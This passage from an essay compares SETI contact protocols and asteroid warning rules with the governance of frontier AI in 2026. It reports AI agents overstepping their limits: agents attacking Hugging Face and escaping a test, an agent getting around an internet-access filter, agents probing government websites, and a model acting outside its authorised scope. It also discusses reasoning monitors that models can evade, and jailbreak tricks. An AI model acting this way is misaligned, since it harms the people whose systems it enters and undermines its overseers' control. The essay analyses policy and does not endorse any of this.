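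The paper came out at an unlucky time. The Planetary Society's *The Geopolitics of a Successful SETI Detection*, an interview with Wright dated 7 October 2022, introduces it as released that week. Washington introduced export controls on advanced chips to China the same month, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

The premises that look weak for an alien signal are much stronger for AI:

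| Premise | Alien signal | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The prize is worth having | Nobody knows until someone decodes it | Customers already pay for it |
| A few sites control it | Only until the coordinates get out | True of advanced chips and the largest data centres |
| The holder can shut others out | Hardly, while the signal lasts | Yes, if the model runs on the holder's servers |
| The holder benefits before rivals catch up | Unlikely, with years between replies | Yes, though perhaps not for long |

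In Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, who campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, lists the bottlenecks in the supply of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia designs most of the leading chips. Unlike radio telescopes, these chips and machines are hard to replace with cheaper equipment.

The United States has tried to control exports of powerful chips to China, with mixed results. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) follows the policy from the original restrictions to Donald Trump's decision in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200. The rules of January 2026 capped exports to China at half the quantity shipped to American customers, required testing in the United States and came with a 25 per cent tariff. Nvidia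 sold $2.4 billion worth of chips from the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in October. By November it had stopped shipping them, without saying why.

Realpolitik explains the restrictions better than it explains the sales, because a government that wanted only to dominate would not sell its rival the means of catching up, even at half volume. But chips earn money, and Nvidia had lobbied for months to sell them, arguing that a ban would help its Chinese competitors. Beijing didn't act desperate for access either. It restricted imports of the H200 to push its companies towards Chinese processors, and about 600,000 of the chips sat in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland. A government shut out of alien knowledge might react more desperately, because it would have no domestic substitute.

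Chinese companies also got around the controls by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. Singh cites an estimate that this could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against it, which the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes as the latest step in limiting China's use of American chips. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that will give companies from China and certain other countries more computing power than about 750 H100 chips provide. Washington took four years to reach this point, even with an industry whose factories it can name, and controlling thousands of satellite dishes would be harder.

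### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted a model directly. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few trusted partners to defend computer systems.

The US government's order came at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first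 known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable's safeguards and made it find software flaws. Anthropic thought the order was a misunderstanding. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and said the experience had damaged trust, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

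The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and access to Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to cooperate on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

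The episode confirms part of what Wisian and Traphagan feared. A state took control of access to a powerful technology within days of its release because of what it believed the technology could do. It didn't need soldiers, because the company was within its jurisdiction and complied with a letter. When the state began to relax the order on 26 June, a group of American organisations regained access to Mythos first. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. A country might react the same way to a rival's monopoly on an alien signal.

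But the order is poor evidence that the government wanted a monopoly. The government's stated worry was misuse, and Americans lost access along with everyone else. The order may not have denied foreigners much, either. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. If the finding is right, it supports Wright's argument that rivals are usually close behind and Wisian's argument that governments act on perceptions.

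Wright and colleagues note that a SETI detection gives nobody an immediate advantage, whereas a group that sends a message and gets an answer starts with a monopoly on the conversation. They think this monopoly is more likely to provoke other states. An AI developer is in the sender's position because it controls access to its model from the first day, and governments have to decide whether to let it keep that control.

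### Whether openness works for AI

The nearest equivalent to publishing an alien signal would be publishing a model's weights, the numbers a developer sets by training it. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, and no company or government can switch it off, so publishing Fable 5's weights would have ended the monopoly on it.

It would also have removed much of the protection. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor each exchange and block dangerous requests. A person running a copy of the weights could leave the classifiers out and would have something much closer to Mythos. Anthropic could add a new classifier within weeks of Amazon's report because every user depended on its servers, but it could not have added one to copies on other people's machines.

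Publishing a model's weights is not always a mistake. Hugging Face relied on an open model to investigate July's attack. When a model's abilities are already widely available, publication adds little danger and makes everyone less dependent on one company or government. Publication is more dangerous when a model can do something harmful that no other available model can. States would also most want to monopolise such models, so Wright's group would most need full openness in the cases where it is least suitable.

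A rival's openness may not reassure governments. Singh reports that Chinese developers fear Washington will restrict or ban their open-weight models, even though anyone can download them.

Wright's other proposals apply better to AI because they involve sharing information about the work without handing over the dangerous part. Developers could publish test results, incidents and the scale of their training runs while keeping the weights secure. Other countries could check some of this from outside. Miotti notes that the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to map the construction of a large AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates. He also warns that such monitoring may stop working if better algorithms and chips make powerful AI possible in smaller facilities.

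After the Fable dispute, Anthropic promised the US government early access to important new models, staff to help its evaluators and prompt warning of serious failures in the safeguards. That should make another sudden order less likely, but it does nothing to reassure China or the European Union, which might reasonably see a closer partnership between a leading developer and one state. Letting evaluators from other countries examine the models too would be the equivalent of Wright's exchange of scientists. Unlike an observatory with public data, developers would have to limit what the visitors could copy.

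## Where the comparison between alien contact and AI fails

A visiting evaluator could ask an AI developer to change a model before releasing it, but the IAA's principles treat the other intelligence as something astronomers cannot change. Any rule borrowed from those principles has to work for AI despite that difference and several others.

### Developers can change a model or stop

An astronomer who detects a signal can only influence what people do about it, whereas an AI developer decides what a model learns from, which behaviour training rewards, and whether anyone gets to use the result. OpenAI stressed in a September post, quoted in Fortune (2026), that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". If so, SETI's rules start too late to be a good model, because they begin with a detection, while rules for AI can apply when a company is still deciding what to build.

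Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks developers have less control than this suggests. In *An Alien Mind*, he writes that AI is "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times and then have to study the result, much as neuroscientists study a brain. They can find small mechanisms inside the system but cannot fully describe what the whole does.

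He describes two main ways of making a model behave well. In one, a grader, usually another AI, checks the model's actions against written principles during training and rewards the ones that comply. This usually works but can fail in situations the training didn't cover. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they kept to a rule against manipulating people to get access, but did other things that went against what OpenAI had taught them. The other method builds on what the model has already learned from human writing, for example by adding texts that encourage good behaviour. But further training on very hard goals can teach a model to distort its well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

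Stopping AI would also be difficult. Pachocki says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but he also says it is steering its research towards self-improving AI because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. A commentary in The Jakarta Post in September 2026 warns against waiting for proof that AI has become an independent intelligence, because by then finance, health care and defence might depend on it so heavily that shutting it down would be "a civilizational rupture".

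People have more control over AI than they would have over aliens, even if that control is poor. Yudkowsky, who wants AI development shut down, acknowledged in 2023 that people could in principle build an AI that cared about them, though he thought nobody knew how. This difference in control matters most early on, because a company can cancel a training run much more easily than a government can remove AI from its hospitals.

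### Models learn from human writing

The public needed a year to make sense of the simulated alien message in A Sign in Space, but chatbots learn from human writing and answer in ordinary sentences. Frontier models also write down their ideas in English as they work, in what Chivers (2026) calls a "scratchpad" in *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts*, and SETI scientists have never expected to receive a similar record from aliens.

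OpenAI has relied on models' written reasoning for safety. It rewards a model for the results of its reasoning and tries not to grade the reasoning itself, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there, and monitors can look for them. But Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which the company often has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

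A shared language can also make a model seem more familiar than it is. Schneier and Sanders point out that people tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, and often know when they are out of their depth. A language model may be just as likely to produce the claim that cabbages eat goats as a wrong answer to a calculus question, and both will sound equally confident. Casinos rotate their dealers and hospital staff count surgical instruments because we have long experience with the mistakes people make, but we have much less experience with AI.

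However, Schneier and Sanders find that some of AI's odd behavior resembles human behavior. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, just as it can change the result of an opinion poll. Some of the tricks that get models to break their rules, such as pretending to be someone else, are also used by con artists. Others would never fool a person, such as spelling out a dangerous request in pictures made of typed characters. These examples come from models of early 2025, and newer models may fail differently.

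AI is alien in some respects and familiar in others. Researchers can test AI to find out which, but they cannot test an alien. Being able to read a model's reasoning is another advantage over SETI, though developers could lose it through how they train their models.

### AI arrives by degrees

Taken literally, a no-reply rule makes no sense for AI, because it is too late to hold a consultation before the first conversation. People have been replying to ChatGPT since 2022, and Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* mentions a billion users.

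Gradual arrival might also give institutions time to adapt. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, examines software that predicts, for example, who will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most of this software still uses decades-old statistical techniques, largely because more complex models are harder to understand and therefore to trust. This evidence suggests that AI will spread slowly where mistakes hurt people most.

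That is less reassuring about the AI companies themselves. Fortune reports that several OpenAI teams have stopped holding office hours to help researchers with problems, because agents now handle much of that work. A dangerous model can also do harm before insurers adopt it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test.

Contact with aliens might be gradual too. Under Principle 1, ambiguous results and long analysis are expected, so astronomers might have a possible detection for years before they could confirm it. An article on Brewminate describes a working group of scholars who argued that listening is already within a "phase of contact", but that is a loose use of "contact", since nobody has heard anything.

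The no-reply rule exists to stop one group from taking an irreversible step before others have had a say. The better defence of the rule is that this purpose does not depend on literal replies. Answering a chatbot is rarely irreversible, but publishing the weights of a powerful model is, and releasing agents onto other people's computers may be. A rule that made developers consult others before taking those steps would keep the purpose of Principle 7 in a very different form.

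Gradual progress may not give much warning, either. Pachocki expects jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones, and he notes that an AI only has to surpass people at enough things, not match them at everything, to become very dangerous.

### There are no light-years of delay

NASA's *Archaeology, anthropology and interstellar communication* recounts that SETI advocates thought many civilizations would be too far away for a meaningful conversation, so people would just listen for the foreseeable future. Such distance would also protect us, because beings light-years away can't do anything to us quickly.

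Even with Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, an astronomer could complete only four exchanges in a 40-year career, whereas a chatbot that takes ten seconds to answer can complete four in under a minute. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. In that time, a radio message to Proxima Centauri would have covered about 0.2 per cent of the distance.

The UN consultations that SETI scientists have in mind could take years without doing much harm, but they would be far too slow for an AI emergency. To make time for similar consultations on AI, someone would have to create a delay deliberately, for example through a law that makes companies wait between training a model and releasing it.

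SETI does include one case without the delay that distance imposes, the visiting probes that Loeb and Gertz worry about. AI resembles a visiting probe more than a distant signal. But a developer can keep an AI system disconnected while people argue, as long as the sandbox holds, and nobody would have that option with a probe.

### Companies sell AI and can answer for it

Unlike an alien, Astra is a company's product. OpenAI sells it, employs the people who trained it, and has executives whom a court can question. One objection to calling an AI alien is that the word hides these people. For example, the statement that AI agents attacked Hugging Face is true, but it leaves out the company that built the agents and ran the test they escaped from.

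Charbonneau similarly argues that the technological threat is "not truly technical, but societal", since it depends on how people choose to use a technology. Her historical example is the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the nineteenth century. They also lobbied the authorities for labour laws, because they feared that employers would use the machines to deprive them of a living. For AI, she points to biased software that unfairly denies people homes and jobs. A landlord who uses such software to turn tenants away is responsible for the harm, which does not come from an outside intelligence as it might in alien contact.

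The comparison can also shift work away from AI companies. Castro writes that his SETI-style institute "would relieve the private sector of the responsibility" for developing tests for AGI and plans for what to do after finding it. He means this as an advantage, and outside tests are often more trustworthy. But unless the companies paid for the institute, somebody else would have to pay to check products the companies profit from.

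Making AI seem mysterious can also help sell it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* calls the timing of Pachocki's warning "a little suspect" because cheaper rivals were putting pressure on OpenAI. It adds that AI marketing has always relied on telling customers to imagine how capable the next model will be.

That suspicion is reasonable but does not make the warning false. Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, calls the frontier labs "lousy messengers" on safety but thinks it would be foolish to ignore them. Pachocki's essay would also be an unlikely advertisement, because he writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wants mandatory safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce against companies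 like his own.

Calling an AI system alien need not excuse its developer. In many countries, someone who keeps a tiger is liable for the harm it does, even if they were careful, because tigers are dangerous and hard to control. If a developer admits that nobody fully understands its product, lawmakers have a similar reason to hold the developer responsible.

### Problems that AI and aliens share

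The comparison is strongest when we ask what another mind wants. Pachocki writes that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence, so nobody can assume that it follows human principles or generalises from them as a person would. The same would be true of aliens, who would have their own evolution and history. Friendly messages from either would be weak evidence of friendly aims.

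Either kind of mind might also be superior to ours, but the working group in the Brewminate article warned against treating whole civilizations as more or less advanced. Columbus and other European explorers thought the people they met in the Americas were less advanced because those people lacked writing, and the article links that idea to decades of servitude. A single ranking is just as misleading for AI. Pachocki says that machine and human intelligence are not directly comparable, and that it is becoming harder to tell exactly how capable a model is. It makes more sense to ask whether a model is superior at a particular task, such as breaking into computers.

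In both METI and AI, a few people can make choices that everyone else has to live with. Someone who sends a message to a star may endanger other people but gains no power over them. With AI, Pachocki worries that a few people with a large computer will be able to do what used to take thousands of experts, which could give them enormous power over everyone else.

### Fears in the mirror

People who know very little about another mind tend to project themselves onto it. SETI scientists often talk about a "cosmic mirror", in which humans see how alike they are compared with aliens. Charbonneau thinks the mirror also reflects their fears. Two scientists who lived with the threat of nuclear weapons, for example, imagined using them to make contact. At the 1971 conference in Armenia, the astronomer James Elliot proposed exploding the combined American and Soviet nuclear arsenals far from Earth,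 so that distant civilizations might see the X-rays and learn of humanity's presence. The plan would also have achieved disarmament. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov suggested setting off nuclear explosions around the solar system as flash lamps to signal prime numbers.

In another article, Charbonneau writes that NASA began its own SETI survey on 12 October 1992, the five-hundredth anniversary of Columbus's landing in the Americas. Astronomers liked the comparison but were uneasy about what it implied. Kathryn Denning, an anthropologist at York University in Toronto who worked on the 2026 Declaration, told The Walrus that she hears the Columbus analogy repeatedly. She calls what happened to Indigenous Americans genocide, but she objects that the argument, as people usually present it, leaves out a great deal.

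Denning's wider criticism, in *Ten Thousand Revolutions* (2006), is about method. She notes that because there are no data about alien civilizations, opinions about them come from different ways of reasoning about the Earth. SETI scientists tend to extrapolate and to rely on a single historical example, where an anthropologist would compare many cultures. Denning doesn't think either approach is simply wrong, and she credits the scientists with a better sense of large scales of space and time.

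Denning is warier of graphs that plot human history and extend the line into the future. In some of them, the author seems to have started with a curve in mind, picked milestones that fit it, dismissed other events as noise, and used the result as proof. She discusses the futurist Ray Kurzweil, among other authors. Twenty years later, Pachocki writes that machines are starting to exceed human intelligence in line with Kurzweil's predictions. If so, Kurzweil deserves some credit, but a forecast that has held up so far may still fail. Denning's question about who chose the milestones also applies to any graph of AI progress.

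Denning also explains why scientists speculate so freely. A physicist can make a bold guess because an experiment will test it, whereas historians rarely get that chance and build their theories more cautiously. Researchers can't test guesses about aliens until they detect some, but they can test guesses about AI whenever a company releases a model. People who write about AI therefore have less excuse for reasoning from aliens when they could look at the models.

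She returned to the subject at an astronomy symposium in March 2026. *What Happens After First Contact?* (Blue Marble Space and Lau, 2026) presents her talk as a case for slowing down. According to its summary, she warned that constant speculation shapes how people see an actual discovery. Archaeologists learn to resist telling stories about people they can't interview, and SETI researchers have even less evidence. Her caution is about interpretation, so citing it as support for slowing down AI training would be a mistake.

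It is still good advice for AI evaluators. Those who expect a scheming alien may mistake an ordinary bug for scheming, while those who expect a normal product may dismiss actual scheming as a bug. Unlike stories about aliens, stories about AI can also affect their subject, because they become part of the text that developers train models on. Pachocki describes methods that steer a model towards the better parts of its training data, which suggests that the worse parts may matter too.

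Choosing a better historical analogy would help only a little. The same NASA volume reports a recommendation that SETI researchers study how ideas have passed within and between cultures, rather than physical encounters like Columbus's. That makes sense for a radio message, which involves no physical contact. AI fits neither kind of example very well. Frank Drake hoped that aliens would give us vast libraries, but humans supplied the library that AI learned from, and AI can now act on real computers.

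### One analogy, opposite policies

The comparison also gives governments no clear guidance, because people who make it reach different conclusions. Castro finds the risks from AGI and from hostile aliens very similar, calling both "hypothetical, unprovable, and potentially catastrophic", and concludes that governments should be patient. He recalls that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Yudkowsky, whom Charbonneau quotes, also compared AI with aliens but concluded that "everyone will die" if development goes ahead.

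Omaar (2023), Castro's colleague at the Center for Data Innovation, goes further than Castro. *Preparing for an AI Apocalypse Is As Preposterous* responds to a statement by AI leaders that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Omaar argues that by the same logic governments should also prioritize the risk of an alien invasion, since many scientists think aliens may exist and Hawking warned that they might conquer us, yet nobody has stopped exploring space.

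| Writer | What AI is supposed to share with aliens | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Omaar | A danger that is possible but far-fetched | Don't slow AI down |
| Castro | A danger that nobody can prove or rule out | Search for AGI, and manage its risks once it appears |
| Russell | A superior intelligence that is on its way | Start preparing now |
| Yudkowsky | A superior intelligence that is hostile | Shut development down |

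These writers disagree about how likely the danger from AI is and how soon it might come, and the comparison with aliens provides no information about either. Each writer had already formed a view on both and chose an alien scenario to fit it. Omaar describes aliens that may not exist, Russell describes aliens that have announced when they will arrive, and Yudkowsky describes aliens that are already enemies.

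Each version also leaves out something important. Omaar's parallel with space exploration is weak because several AI companies are openly trying to produce superhuman AI, whereas space companies aren't trying to produce aliens. Castro wrote that the models of the time were not the ones provoking fears about human survival, a claim that would be hard to make after the incidents of 2026. Yudkowsky's image assumes hostility, which he would need to demonstrate. His separate arguments for expecting a superhuman AI to be dangerous are a better basis for judging his position.

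The history of colonialism can also support opposite comparisons. Hawking compared aliens to Columbus, which put humans in the position of the Native Americans. In *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, Degroot (2026) puts humans in the position of the colonizers. He suggests that AI systems may be becoming so capable that exploiting them has disturbing echoes of imperialism, and argues that humanity should align itself with the needs of AI as well as the other way round. He thinks this resemblance should affect how we treat machines even if they can never truly think like people. But whether a machine has needs depends on evidence about the machine, not on the resemblance to imperialism, and Degroot himself says it is unclear whether current models think.

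The commentary in The Jakarta Post argues for precaution without mentioning aliens. It says that when harm could be systemic and irreversible, "preparation must precede certainty", as with insurance and pandemic plans. A sceptic can dispute that by asking how likely the harm is and what the preparations would cost. An argument about aliens is harder to assess because nobody can check what the aliens would be like.

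## Whether the rules are weak because no counterpart has appeared

SETI's principles have been non-binding for 37 years, and nobody has detected an extraterrestrial intelligence in that time. Three explanations fit this history. Governments may have had no reason to write stronger rules, and would write them once a counterpart appeared. The Academy may lack the authority to bind anyone. Or the governments that have the authority may gain nothing by using it. Asteroids and AI help to test these explanations, because both are real and people have already had to use the rules they made for them.

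### How the Academy adopted the Declaration

Part of the Declaration's weakness is deliberate, because Garrett and colleagues chose not to have institutions sign it. As a result, no observatory or university has made a promise that others could hold it to.

Going without signatures may matter little. A discoverer from outside SETI would never have signed anything, and signing a voluntary text creates little legal duty anyway. An observatory that wanted a firmer rule could bind its users by contract, making silence after a detection a condition of using its telescope, whether or not the Academy collected signatures.

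Few people took part in the drafting. The drafters used ChatGPT to help summarise what committee members wrote in the spring of 2025. In August, only 30 of the more than 350 people they invited to comment replied. Of the 27 who rated the draft overall, more than 70 per cent gave it at least eight out of ten. The International Academy of Astronautics later announced that the update had "involved more than 350 SETI researchers and practitioners", though most of them seem only to have received an e-mail inviting them to comment.

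The committee discussed the text in Sydney on 1 October 2025, with about 35 people in the room and 12 online. Garrett (2025), in *Notes from the Chair*, records that a simple majority of the votes cast would be enough to adopt it, and he mentions no minimum turnout. Many researchers wanted to join the committee, but Garrett explains that it could not appoint new members that year because the Academy was still revising its rules for committees. Denning told the meeting that the committee needed more expertise from other disciplines and a better balance of men and women.

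The members voted on the text in December 2025 and January 2026. *A new version of the SETI protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2026) reports "a very high approval rate among voters" but doesn't give the number of voters. The Academy's Board of Trustees then adopted the text too. The September 2025 draft had named only the SETI Committee as the adopting body, while the final version names the Academy as a whole. This gives the text somewhat more standing, although the Academy is still a private organisation.

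The Declaration's choice of verbs also keeps it weak. Lawyers usually write "shall" for a duty and "should" for a recommendation. In the International Academy of Astronautics' final text, researchers "shall" use their best efforts to see that their institution publishes updates and "shall" keep to the highest ethical standards, but the rule on replying uses "should". On paper, then, researchers have a firmer duty to try to get updates published than to refrain from replying. The text has no penalties or complaints procedure, and as Cooper notes, the protocols have no legal standing to forbid anything.

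### The reception in Antalya

The drafters formally presented the Declaration on 6 October 2026 at the International Astronautical Congress in Antalya, Türkiye. The session's programme, IAF's *SETI and Society* (2026), lists their 15-minute keynote lecture, followed by twelve shorter talks on subjects that included the safety of researchers, a simulated alien message and the songs of humpback whales.

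The drafters' colleagues gave the Declaration the most prominent place in the session. That was a friendly reception, but the drafters had already consulted this community, and the session was a small part of the congress. According to Yeni Şafak's *World's largest space congress opens in Türkiye's Antalya*, the congress had more than 10,000 people and 4,000 presentations.

Two days before the SETI session in Antalya, ministers, members of parliament and space agency chiefs meeting there adopted the Antalya Declaration, which calls for peaceful, sustainable and responsible approaches to space. Thirty-two participants from 21 countries endorsed it. Officials were evidently willing to support general principles about space publicly, but the SETI Declaration has no place for governments to sign, so its presentation could not show whether any government would accept it.

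The Academy plans to lodge the text with the United Nations, as it did with the earlier papers in 2000. Garrett does not seem to want the Academy to have more power than this. He told Cooper he was "pretty sure" the SETI Committee would advise against replying to a signal, but he doesn't think scientists are better placed than anyone else to decide. In Central Florida Public Media's *What comes next?* (2026), he says astronomers should do astronomy and "leave it to other people to decide" whether a reply is in the planet's interest.

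### What each explanation predicts

If the rules are weak because no counterpart has appeared, they should become stronger soon after one does. SETI has no evidence on this, but space law offers a partial counterexample. It shows that governments can make a binding rule about something that may not exist, if they have a reason to. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 obliges states to avoid harming the Earth's environment by bringing back extraterrestrial matter. Governments accepted that duty two years before astronauts brought back the first Moon rocks, and nobody has yet found an alien microbe. The United States and the Soviet Union both expected to land on the Moon soon, and each probably wanted the other to be careful.

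If the rules are weak for lack of authority, they should stay weak wherever the bodies that write them cannot command the people who have to follow them. The Academy plainly has no such power. Avi Loeb's attempt to get a protocol for interstellar objects suggests that higher bodies have the same problem. In his account, reported in Watson's *Besser, wenn keine Aliens kommen*, the UN responded cautiously and suggested that the International Astronomical Union might be the right body, and the Union told him that setting up a committee would take two years. The object that prompted his request, 3I/ATLAS, appeared in the summer of 2025 and was soon on its way out of the solar system, so the committee would have been too late for it.

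Governments have authority over nearly everyone who could reply to a signal, because they license radio transmitters and pay for most of the big ones. As Gertz pointed out, a few countries could control interstellar messages without waiting for others to agree. Governments have had this power since long before 1989 and have mostly not used it, so a lack of authority cannot fully explain why the rules are weak.

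The remaining explanation is that governments have had no incentive to act. When the Academy asked them in 1996 to propose its draft at the UN, each apparently preferred that another go first. Their reluctance made sense, since a minister would have had to take time from other work for a problem that might never arise. Even the people who wrote the protocols do not expect to need them soon. Michaud told Central Florida Public Media that the probability of contact in his lifetime was "slender". Garrett thought finding evidence of life elsewhere, though not necessarily intelligent life, was very doable by about 2080.

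### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Planetary defence, or protecting the Earth from asteroids, shows how a voluntary system can work when it has real objects to follow. Two bodies do most of the international work. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) tracks asteroids and issues warnings, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) plans possible spacecraft missions in response. New Space Economy's *The World's First Official Potential Asteroid Impact Notification* (2025) reports that IAWN was set up following United Nations recommendations.

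A telescope in Chile first observed the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. By late January its chance of hitting Earth in 2032 had passed 1 per cent, the level at which IAWN sends out a warning. Its notice, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), went to two named officials, the chair of SMPAG and the planetary defence officer at the UN's Office for Outer Space Affairs, which was to pass it on to member states.

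| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | Not yet known | A telescope in Chile observes the asteroid |
| 29 January 2025 | 1.3% | The network notifies SMPAG and the UN |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | The probability reaches its peak |
| 19 February 2025 | 1.5% | New observations begin to rule out an impact |
| 20 February 2025 | 0.28% | The probability falls below the 1% threshold |
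| 24 February 2025 | 0.004% | The network sends its final notification |

Sky at Night Magazine's *Phew! 'City killer' asteroid won't hit our Moon after all* gives the figures for 18 to 20 February. The estimated risk more than doubled and then almost disappeared, as such estimates usually do. Astronomers start with a wide range of possible paths. If the Earth takes up about one hundredth of that range, and all the paths are equally likely, the chance of an impact is about 1 per cent. If better observations halve the range and the Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to about 2 per cent, although the asteroid has not changed course. Once the range no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing.

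The asteroid also led the network to write more detailed rules. According to the meeting summary (IAWN 2025), its steering committee decided after the first notice to issue another if the chance of impact rose above 10 per cent, fell below 1 per cent, or was still above 1 per cent when the asteroid faded from view in about April. Ten per cent was already the agreed threshold for starting to prepare on the ground. The network sent the all-clear less than four weeks after the first warning (IAWN 2025).

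An impact on the Moon remained possible for another year, until NASA (2026) ruled that out too, using James Webb Space Telescope observations of the asteroid from 18 and 26 February 2026. IAWN's *2024 YR4* (2026) dates the announcement to 5 March.

The SETI Declaration has neither a numerical threshold nor a rule for updating the UN as the evidence changes. Researchers could write both, using the probability in the Rio Scale. Under an equivalent of the asteroid rule, SETI scientists would notify the UN when J reached 6, and BLC1 would have fallen short. But NASA and ESA calculate the chance of an impact from measured positions, while the probability that a signal comes from aliens depends on people's answers to a questionnaire. Two careful teams could easily disagree about that probability by a factor of ten.

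Observing real objects also gives people practice. IAWN's *22nd Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2026) describes the network's seventh observing campaign, which followed a different asteroid in September and October 2025. SETI scholars have to invent more of their material. The programme of one SETI workshop, *Post-Detection Futures*, includes a risk register and scenarios for use at the Antalya congress.

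False alarms such as BLC1 have let SETI astronomers practise checking signals, and checking is now the most detailed part of their planning. They have never had a confirmed signal to reply to, and they still have no procedure for replying. This difference supports the idea that at least some of the rules are vague because no counterpart has appeared.

The absence of a counterpart does not explain why the SETI rules are voluntary, because the asteroid rules are voluntary too. ESA, whose representative chairs SMPAG, wrote that if the chance of impact stayed above 1 per cent, the group would make recommendations to the UN and might start to evaluate spacecraft missions, but it could not order anyone to launch one. The network also had a reason to act, since almost nobody benefits from an asteroid impact, and people with the power to act, since its members come from the agencies that own the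 telescopes and spacecraft. According to SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group*, the heads of the national delegations make up the steering committee and agree the group's terms of reference.

The International Academy of Astronautics works on planetary defence as well as SETI. In 2025, IAWN told COPUOS that SMPAG was preparing an exercise for the Academy's Planetary Defense Conference. The Academy has no more authority in planetary defence than in SETI, but its conference can still contribute to a working system because space agencies do the work that needs money and equipment.

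Governments never had to make the harder political decision of who could accept the risk of a failed deflection on other people's behalf, which resembles the decision they would face about replying to aliens. A failed attempt to deflect the asteroid could have moved the impact from one country to another. The possible impact zone ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to northern India, far from the United States and Europe, whose agencies could have led a mission. The asteroid may also have been too small to involve SMPAG. Xataka On's *The probability of an impact from asteroid 2024 YR4 has increased* puts the group's minimum at 50 metres, and ESA estimated the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 metres.

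### What followed the AI incidents of 2026

With AI, the counterpart can already act. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, the companies changed their behaviour within weeks, without waiting for a law.

For two weeks in August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and training rewards good results. According to the company's September post *Path to Astra*, its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

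OpenAI announced another pause in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got around a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI ended that run and said it would also pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

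OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story, says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A cautious company would hold back such a model, but so might a purely commercial one, because few customers want an agent that does things they haven't authorised.

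Anthropic's advance promise to pause was a poor guide to what it later did. Until February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling more dangerous models, included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped the pledge that month. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Six months later, it paused some of its work anyway. These pauses were narrower than the old pledge and lasted only weeks, so they don't replace it. Still, the company weakened its written rule while the danger was hypothetical and acted more cautiously after its own models had broken into other people's systems.

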